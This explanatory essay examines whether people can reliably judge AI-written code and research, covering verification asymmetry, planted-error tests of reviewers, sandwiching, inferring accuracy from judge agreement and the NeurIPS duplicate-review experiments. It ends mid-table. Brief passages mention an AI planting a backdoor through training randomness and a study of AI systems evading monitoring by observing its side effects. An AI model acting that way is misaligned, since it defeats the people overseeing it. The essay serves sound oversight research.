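# Can humans remain reliable judges of AI-produced research and code?

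## What does it take to judge AI work reliably?

Judging a piece of AI work means deciding whether it is good enough to use. Suppose an engineer in a research group is reviewing two items from an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The first is a rewrite of the group's code for splitting data into one set for training a model and another for testing it. The second is a draft paper reporting that a new training method makes language models more honest. If she approves them, colleagues will build on the code and other groups will cite the paper.

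EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026 on GitHub, a platform where programmers keep and share code, up from 17% in March. The September count of 110 million was roughly six times the March figure. In mathematics, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call that release industrial pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and the human attention this takes is in short supply. One can accept their point about attention and still think better of the manuscripts than they do.

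Human work, the standard for comparison, also contains errors. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger sorts 656 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv before August 2026 by the counterexamples found to their claims. About 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had a minor error that was simple to fix. Of 137 papers from August and September, two (1.5%) had a major error. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them.

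### The basic terms

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base. Someone reviews it, and if the review goes well, a maintainer, a person responsible for the code base, merges it into the code everyone uses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which developers use to compare AI systems. The program that does the scoring is an automated grader. For code, the grader is usually a set of tests that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A judge, or evaluator, is any person or program that decides whether the work is good enough, such as a reviewer, a maintainer or an automated grader.

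Ground truth is the correct verdict on a piece of work, even if nobody ever discovers it. For example, the agent's new routine either puts some records into both the training and testing parts or it does not. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic, says in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the ground truth usually exists, but judges seldom have access to it and must rely on various proxies. Other work may have no single correct verdict.

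Consistency is how much a judge agrees with other judges or with their own earlier verdicts. Accuracy is how often the verdicts match the ground truth. Two reviewers who approve every code change without reading it agree with each other 100% of the time, and if 80% of the changes are sound, both are also 80% accurate. Consistency is much easier to measure than accuracy, which requires a known answer or a substitute for one.

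A judge can err by approving flawed work (false acceptance) or by rejecting sound work (false rejection). People tend to find out about false acceptances because the flaw eventually causes a problem. False rejections are easy to undercount, since a reviewer who turns down sound work rarely learns that it was sound.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How well a judge can do depends heavily on the task. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in November 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on this distinction.

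A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts agree on what counts as success. Writing a function that sorts a list is crisp, and so is proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. Examples include deciding whether to divide a program into a few large parts or many small ones, and judging what a paper's results imply.

People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognising a bus in a photograph, which nearly everyone can do even though few could write down a rule for it. They call a fuzzy task hard-to-supervise only when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Their main research example is combining many studies that share assumptions and methods into one estimate of whether an AI system is safe. A code example would be predicting which of two designs will be easier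 to change in five years, if reviewers regularly prefer the tidier-looking one and it regularly proves harder to change.

Adding reviewers reduces independent errors but not systematic ones, which reviewers share. If three reviewers each misjudge 20% of items, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three misjudge the same items, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

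Real work mixes these kinds of task. Bowkis and colleagues class writing code for an experiment as crisp, but they also point out that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgement calls about detail. For example, the data-splitting routine's rule that no record may appear in both parts seems clear, but someone has to decide whether two records that differ by one comma are the same record.

The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" more broadly, for any task that is hard to evaluate, including one with a clear goal when it is hard to check whether the goal was met. It treats human grading, such as asking maintainers whether they would merge a change, as one gold standard for these tasks. Human grading takes time, so benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can score quickly.

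### Is checking easier than producing?

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) bases much of its case for automated research on the claim that checking work takes much less effort than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. If this is true of research, people can leave the work to AI and spend their time checking it.

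Leike gives more specific evidence from academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least a few months of full-time work, which Leike puts at over 1,000 hours. Four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours. Yet in an experiment on the conference's reviewing, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for papers rated highly enough for a prominent slot. Leike concludes that reviewers can learn a lot about a paper's quality with a small fraction of the effort it took to write.

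The 77% measures only consistency, and much of it could arise by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them (both accepting 6.25% and both rejecting 56.25%). Because the actual agreement is higher, the reviewers must be responding to something in common. Leike limits the conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

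Leike also appeals to the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which most computer scientists believe and which would mean that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture is no reason to think that approving a paper on honesty in language models is such a problem.

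Tasks vary widely in how hard they are to check compared with doing them, as Wei (2025) shows in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A finished Sudoku takes moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, reading code for correctness is tedious, but a good set of tests lets anyone check a solution quickly. Somebody still has to write the tests, and they cover only what that person thought of.

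Suppose the routine written by the engineer's agent removes exact duplicates but keeps records that differ by a stray space, so that some of the test data also appears in the training data. The code runs, the tests pass and later results look a little too good. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, concedes that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code, but argues that confirming a bug is much easier once somebody has pointed to the line and the input that trigger it. That seems right, and it is the main hope behind using AI to assist reviewers. However, it helps reviewers more with rejecting code than with approving it, because one confirmed bug is enough to send a change back, but having no more reported bugs to check does not establish that the code is sound.

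Leike (2022) describes harder cases, in which whoever produced the work may be hostile. A reviewer who fears that code will do damage cannot run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. An AI system could also plant a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger unwanted behaviour, in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

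The paper on honesty can fail in a different way. Suppose its test consists of factual questions, and the new training method also teaches the model facts. The score then rises because the model knows more, whether or not it has become more honest. Every number in the paper is correct, and the code does what the text describes. To catch the flaw, the engineer has to think of a comparison that is missing from the paper, which is close to designing the experiment herself.

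Human reviewers may be unable to understand some arguments. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for very capable AI could rest on concepts unfamiliar to people, or on rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read, and more review time would not help with those. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote in January that people could still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods would stop working in the same way once they could not. Leike also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had worked on them for a good part of 2025. By November, DeMillo and Lipton were calling OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts unreadable, though neither critic is neutral.

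Leike replies to the pessimists that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be stuck as well, since anyone who found a solution could not convince the others of it. But a field can advance without its members being good judges of single papers. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Repeated testing corrected that error, but it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and badly where acting on a wrong verdict does harm before anyone can correct it. An engineer with two approvals due this afternoon cannot wait years for a correction, so Leike's claim is most useful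 to her for the parts of the work that she can run, or where someone can show her the fault.

### What a reviewer's errors do to the accepted work

How much a judge's mistakes matter also depends on the quality of the work being judged. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 changes, 20% of them flawed, and catches 70% of the flawed ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. Then the AI improves and only 5% of its changes are flawed, but the remaining flaws are subtler and the reviewer catches 30% of them.

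| | Earlier AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes among 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Flawed changes caught | 140 | 15 |
| Flawed changes accepted | 60 | 35 |
| Sound changes rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Changes accepted in total | 780 | 890 |
| Flawed share of accepted changes | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Rejections that are mistakes | 80 of 220 (36%) | 95 of 110 (86%) |
| Verdicts that match the ground truth | 86% | 87% |

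In general, if *p* is the share of flawed work, *c* the share of flawed work that the reviewer catches and *r* the share of sound work that she rejects, the flawed share of what she accepts is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

The accepted work got better even though the judge got worse. Her accuracy rose slightly, from 86% to 87%, because nearly all the changes are now sound and she still judges 90% of those correctly. But her review is now much less useful. With the earlier AI, it cut the flawed share from 20% to 7.7% and rejected 80 good changes. With the improved AI, it cuts the share from 5% to 3.9% and rejects 95 good changes, more than six for every flaw caught. If her catch rate fell to 10%, the rate at which she rejects sound work, her review would not reduce the flawed share at all.

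The number of flaws can rise even as their share falls. If the improved AI submits six times as many changes, 210 flawed ones get through, up from 60. The table also counts all flaws equally, though a subtle flaw may well do more harm than an obvious one.

The reviewer sees none of this. She sees only 890 acceptances and 110 rejections, and she would see the same totals if the AI had not improved at all and her catch rate had dropped to 15%. In that case, 170 of the 890 accepted changes (19%) would be flawed, compared with 3.9% in the scenario where the AI improved.

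To tell those two explanations apart, we have to check the reviewer, and the checker can also be wrong. Leike describes the same problem with AI assistants that look for bugs. Proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test case, and then someone has to look for bugs in the test case.

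## How can a judge be tested when the right answer is unknown?

We can test the engineer reviewing the AI's changes by slipping in some changes with deliberate flaws. We know the right verdict on those, so we can count how many flaws she catches. Known answers can also come from later events, from people who know more than she does, or from research that others have already finished. Another method needs no known answers, only the rates at which several judges agree.

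### Planting known faults

*Keep calm and carry on* describes a test of reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three accepted articles and sent the articles to more than 600 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article. On average, they reported between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

Such counts can understate what reviewers notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a similar *BMJ* test recalled calling the paper unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller critique on request. The paper had eight planted errors, so that reviewer reached the right verdict but could score at most three out of eight. When a judge only has to accept or reject, it is better to score the verdict than the number of errors found.

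The result also depends on who chooses the faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the models. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, often by deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions.

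Litvak spread the errors evenly over many types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. One could estimate this by dividing the number of errors of each type found in real papers by the catch rate for that type. If reviewers catch a type 10% of the time, each error they find would count as ten. As Litvak points out, this doesn't work for types that no system catches, which are the ones we most want to know about.

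Litvak did not measure false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also gave the AI reviewers an unaltered copy of each paper, and most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%. But an unaltered copy may contain real mistakes, so each complaint about it has to be checked. Zubeldia and colleagues used programs to check the mathematical and numerical complaints and panels of AI models to check the rest. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers themselves checked all 316 complaints that an AI checker had raised about 60 papers. To find out what the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers they had co-written.

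Tests with planted faults can also contain hints that make the faults easier to find. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke specialist rules, such as how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, and asked AI models to review the code. In one early run, comments in the code stated the rules, so the reviewer only had to compare the comments with the code. Later, an unused line turned out to hint at one of the bugs. One model had caught that bug in all five runs, but it caught it in only two of five after Zietsman removed the line. Another model opened the files that contained the specifications. People can pick up hints too, and a reviewer who suspects a test may read more carefully than usual.

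LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, took elaborate steps to avoid this. In September 2010 a few insiders secretly added a fake signal to the detectors. Their colleagues knew that such tests happened, but not whether this signal was one. They analysed it for months, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce a discovery. LIGO's *DARM recon* explains that the test was secret because it covered the people as well as the equipment and software.

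The fake signal that the organisers revealed in March 2011 contained mistakes, because the insiders had made it with old software that had two bugs. As a result, the analysts seemed to have misjudged the kind of objects that had merged and their place in the sky. LIGO also warned that the first real signal might look nothing like the exercise. Real bugs and flawed papers might likewise look nothing like the ones planted to test a judge.

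### Waiting for the truth to come out

Later events can expose faults that nobody thought to plant. When a program fails, for example, someone can trace the failure to the change that caused it and look up in the records who approved it. This works only if faults cause noticeable trouble and somebody finds the cause.

The reviewer of the earlier AI's code accepted 780 changes, 60 of them flawed (7.7%). If 40% of those flaws come to light within a year, her record will show 24 bad approvals (3.1%), less than half her true error rate. An equally skilled colleague reviewing payment software might look much worse, because customers complain when they are charged twice.

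Rejected work usually has no later outcome, so her record leaves out the 80 sound changes she turned down. A team could run a random sample of rejected changes on a separate copy of the system, but it would have to spend resources on work it had decided not to use. Outcomes can also make a correct approval look wrong, since a sound change may fail because someone later altered the code around it.

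In research, evidence that a result is false can be slow to appear and easy to miss. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* notes that studies overturning a positive finding often go unpublished, and that nobody has had time to replicate the newest papers. So a reviewer who approved a false result three years ago may still have no known mistakes.

### Having experts grade people who know less

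In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test human oversight of AI, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end. The non-experts stand in for people supervising an AI that knows more than anyone, but in the test there are still experts who can check the result.

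In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with a model now several generations old. Participants answered difficult exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story, which they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with the model but were not told whether its answers were right.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
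|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Several features of the experiment make these results less informative about real oversight. Bowman and colleagues used published answer keys instead of live experts, and they showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They also excluded two of the ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided. The design requires people who lack the relevant skill, but excluding the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

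The answer key exposed overconfidence that participants could not have seen for themselves. On the exam questions where their pooled confidence reached the maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A non-expert works with a model to write the requirements for a program, and an expert evaluates how well the document matches what the non-expert wanted.

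Sandwiching needs experts who are right. Bowkis and colleagues recommend it for research on hard-to-supervise tasks, using test tasks that are hard for novices but easy for experts. Novices usually make mistakes because they lack knowledge, but experts may make them because their whole field shares a false assumption. A method that supplies missing facts could bring novices up to expert level without correcting that assumption.

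Cotra is more hopeful, and guesses that methods that worked in several sandwiching experiments have a good chance of working when no person is more capable than the model. A commenter on the post doubts that the experiments will go well. Although people have hired lawyers for centuries, a business owner who knows no law still has trouble getting as good a contract as a legally trained owner would. If that comparison is right, many sandwiching experiments will fail, and the failures will be useful to know about.

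For fuzzy tasks, the choice of human raters also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each group's combined scores were reliable, so reliability doesn't settle which group the judge should match.

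### Using finished research that the judge has not seen

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing judges on research problems that people have already solved. For example, researchers could give an AI agent a project's notes, meeting records and code up to a certain date, then compare what it does next with what people did. Non-experts could also work on solved problems with AI help, using different ways of reviewing one another's work.

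The judge must not know the answer. If the judge is an AI model, the result must be newer than its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. But people have had less time to find mistakes in newer results, so the answers we can safely hide are often the ones we are least sure of. Using an older model allows older and better-tested results, but the model is then a weaker judge. The judge must also have no internet access, or it may look the answer up.

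A model may know the works a paper cites even if the paper itself is too new for the model to have seen. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in papers newer than every model's cutoff, and some of the errors misrepresented what a cited work had found. In astrophysics, their own system, which has to fetch and read the cited works, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, two models with no access to the cited works caught about 58% to 60%, slightly more than the system that read them. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models know the machine-learning literature better. A judge tested on machine-learning papers might therefore look much better than it would in a field it knows less about.

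Finished projects are also a selected sample, because abandoned ones seldom leave a clear answer to compare with, even though recognising a dead end early is part of good research judgement. On a fuzzy task, a judge who would have run a different experiment from the original team's is not necessarily wrong.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

When three people have reviewed the same changes and the right answers are unknown, their disagreements still give evidence of how reliable each person is. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) explains that two judges who never make mistakes never disagree, while a judge who is close to guessing disagrees with good judges about half the time.

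To turn this into a formula, assume that each judge calls every item either sound or flawed, is equally accurate on both kinds, and errs independently of the others. Let *p*₁ be the accuracy of judge 1 and *a*₁₂ the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Now define *c*₁₂ = 2*a*₁₂ − 1, which is 0 if they agree half the time and 1 if they always agree. Multiplying out gives

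*c*₁₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

The same holds for the other pairs. If we multiply *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and divide by *c*₂₃, the terms for judges 2 and 3 cancel:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃.

Say judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then *c*₁₂ = 0.48, *c*₁₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂₃ = 0.24. This gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃ = 0.64, so 2*p*₁ − 1 = 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) derives an equivalent formula for error rates, along with confidence intervals.

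Those intervals matter because the estimate is sensitive to chance. With 100 items, judges whose true agreement rate is 62% could easily agree on only 57% of them. If 57% is used as the agreement rate between judges 2 and 3, the formula gives judge 1 an impossible accuracy of 102%.

Taking the square root also gives two solutions. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70%. We normally choose the higher figures because we assume that judges do better than guessing, which may be false on a task that is hard to supervise.

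Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a more general method, which allows for judges who are better at recognising sound work than flawed work. It starts with a guess at the true verdicts, uses it to estimate each judge's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It still assumes that, among items with the same true verdict, one judge's mistakes are statistically independent of another's. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that AI judges violate this assumption because they share training data and have similar designs.

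The formula can fail badly when judges share blind spots. The table compares two groups of three judges, each reviewing 100 items.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 70% |
| Items all three get right | 72.9 | 52 |
| Items exactly one gets wrong | 24.3 | 27 |
| Items exactly two get wrong | 2.7 | 0 |
| Items all three get wrong | 0.1 | 21 |
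| Unanimous verdicts | 73 | 73 |
| Agreement between any two judges | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 90% | 90% |

In both groups, each judge is the lone dissenter on nine items. The two groups could have cast identical votes and differed only in which votes were correct, so no formula that uses only the votes could tell them apart.

A few known answers would help show whether the judges share blind spots. Suppose we find the correct verdicts for ten randomly chosen items on which the judges all agreed. We have about a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake if the judges share blind spots, compared with about 1% if their errors are independent. But the ten answers can't come from a fourth judge with the same blind spots. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when some known answers are available, correcting the scores of all the AI judges usually works better than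 keeping only the most accurate judges.

Real judges do share errors, though how much this distorts the results varies. Joglekar and colleagues tried their method on people comparing photographs, classifying images and grading coursework. The judges tended to get the same hard items wrong, but the confidence intervals were still mostly about right. For the image classification, however, the "correct" answer was the majority vote, so a mistake most people shared would have gone undetected. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

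Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from 2024 and 2025 decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. (In the blind-spot example above it is 0.57.) The effective number of independent votes among *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* is

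*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

which comes to about 2.2 for the nine models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote here, 70.7% against 72.0%, and slightly better on another set of items. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the pattern also held on a test with fixed correct answers.

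### Two checkers who miss the same faults

Shared errors also weaken a second check. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults independently, both miss 9%. In general, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 30% of flawed changes and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, of the changes. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, both would miss about 17%. Out of 200 flawed changes, one checker lets 60 through, two independent checkers let 18 through, and two checkers with a correlation of 0.5 let 39 through. The second checker still helps, but at that correlation it catches only half as many of the first checker's misses as an independent checker would.

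Correlation between checkers does more harm to estimates of how many faults remain. If the checkers are independent, we can estimate checker B's catch rate from the share of checker A's finds that B also finds, and then work out the total number of faults. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. In the correlated case, each checker finds 140 faults, and 119 of these are the same. B therefore seems to catch 85% of faults (119 out of 140), which implies a total of about 165. Together the two have found 161, so about four seem to remain, but the true number is 39.

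### Where the checking can stop

If every judge needs another judge to check them, the process never ends. We can avoid this by testing a judge against a later outcome, a fault we planted, or a mechanical check (a calculation or comparison that a program can carry out). None of these depends on another judge's opinion of the finished work.

Mechanical checks can catch errors that reviewers all miss. One of Zietsman's bugs broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Four AI models missed it in all 20 attempts, while a test that stated the rule caught it. Zietsman wrote the test knowing where the bug was, so the result shows that a test can catch such a bug when somebody knows the rule, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary tests would include that rule. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, an AI agent that could write and run its own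 checks caught 91% of the planted numerical errors but only 27% of the citation errors.

Comparing two documents can be nearly as mechanical. *Randomly auditing research labs* cites a project that compared 67 recent medical trials with their original plans and found that 58 reported different outcomes from the ones planned. That comparison cannot show whether the planned outcomes were worth measuring.

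The engineer could use all three on her two approvals. A program can list every test record that exactly duplicates a training record, but a person still has to judge near-duplicates. She could delete a comparison from an older paper and see whether her group's reviewers notice that it is missing. That tests them on a gap she already knows about, and the gap in the honesty paper may be of a kind she has never considered. Later use may show that models trained with the new method still deceive people, but other groups may have built on the paper by then. If she rejects the paper, that evidence may never appear.

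## How well do experts judge research?

If the engineer approves the paper on honesty, her group will probably send it to a conference, where other experts decide whether to publish it. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how much such decisions depend on who makes them. Each time, the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two independent committees.

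### Two committees, one paper

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, set the 2021 results beside those from 2014.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
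| The same share if committees chose at random | 75% | 77% |

In 2021 the committees agreed on 77% of the papers, the figure Leike cites, but 85% of those were papers that neither committee accepted. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. That is better than chance, but about half the programme would have been different if the conference had been rerun.

Leike also cites 94% agreement on which papers deserved a prominent slot. One set of committees chose 29 papers for those slots and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Committees choosing so few papers at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would leave out nearly every paper. So the 94% is hardly any evidence that reviewers can recognise the best papers.

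Disagreement puts a lower limit on how often the committees were wrong. If every paper has a correct verdict, one of the two committees was wrong about each of the 203 disputed papers. That makes at least 203 mistakes in 1,764 verdicts, or 11.5%. The experiment sets no upper limit, because both committees may have been wrong about any paper on which they agreed.

Many of the disputed papers may have had no single correct verdict, though. The organisers showed the senior reviewers in charge of these papers what the other committee had written, and received answers about 99 of the 203. Reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%.

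In some other disputes, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them for a prominent slot, because they judged that each had a fatal flaw. Most submissions go to only one committee, so nobody knows how many published papers have a flaw that a second committee would have found.

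Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the source of the disagreement in the 2014 experiment, which they had organised. They modelled each reviewer's score *y* as a sum of three parts:

*y* = *f* + *b* + *e*,

where *f* is the quality that a paper's reviewers agree on, *b* is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *e* is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leaving generosity aside, then, half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

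In a simulation based on these figures, with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, compared with about 50% for the real committees. Each committee in 2014 accepted only about 40 of the duplicated papers, so the gap could be due to chance. But the 2021 committees accepted about 200 each and also agreed on only half, which is harder to explain by chance if reviewers were about as subjective as in 2014. The simulation leaves out the discussions that lead to a final decision, and these may add some randomness. In 2021 they did little to bring the two committees' scores closer, as the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews came in and 0.586 at the end.

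Reviewers of the same paper also notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points the first had raised. If reviewers pick their points independently, each finds about a quarter of what there is to find, which is close to the 30% of planted errors the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught. The comparison is rough, because not every criticism is a good one. Even the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored only 48% on a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well supported.

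### Do higher scores mean better papers?

Cortes and Lawrence warn against making consistency the main aim of reviewing. They see a benefit in reviewers making different mistakes, since a mistake that all of them make could shut out a whole type of paper.

To get closer to measuring accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

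This may judge the reviewers too harshly, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations measure influence, and a false result can be influential, so the reviewers' scores may have tracked rigour that citations would not reveal. Still, neither experiment gives the engineer much reason to treat conference acceptance as confirmation that the training method makes models more honest.

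### The same judge a few weeks later

Judges also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human idea from a recent paper in their field. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know it would be repeated.

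The study collected 7,938 ratings across seven ideas, nine rating scales and two rounds, but only 63 pairs of ratings show how consistent the researchers' overall verdicts on an unchanged idea were. The test–retest reliability of those verdicts was about 0.59 in the main analysis, and the highest estimate was 0.74, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. By the study's calculation, one person's score must change by more than 4.4 points on the 0–10 scale before we can be confident that the change is more than noise.

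Even these figures may overstate how reliable the judges are. Each researcher rated a different human idea, so someone who gives every idea an 8 counts as perfectly reliable without having distinguished good ideas from bad ones. The weight that the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity seemed fairly stable, but they changed their minds about how well the idea met those criteria.

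Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first-round ratings and had it choose new ideas for the second round from the same pool. The AI ideas then scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the score for the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each person's change on the human idea, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than in the first round. Without this adjustment, a developer might well have reported the higher scores as progress.

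The word "drifts" in the study's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the corrected result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45. The tuning may have helped a little, or the researchers may not have become more generous at all. But without including an unchanged idea, a developer could not have seen that the gain might come from the judges.

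### Choosing which project to run

Choosing a project means judging research before anyone has done it. In August, Anthropic published *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested how well people and AI models do this in AI safety, a field where AI may soon do much of the research.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to them, and the team added some more. For each of 45 questions, the model wrote 80 new proposals, and a mostly automated process selected three. One proposal was to test whether an AI system trying to evade monitoring benefits from observing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

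Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the resulting 135 proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the other pair.

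| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

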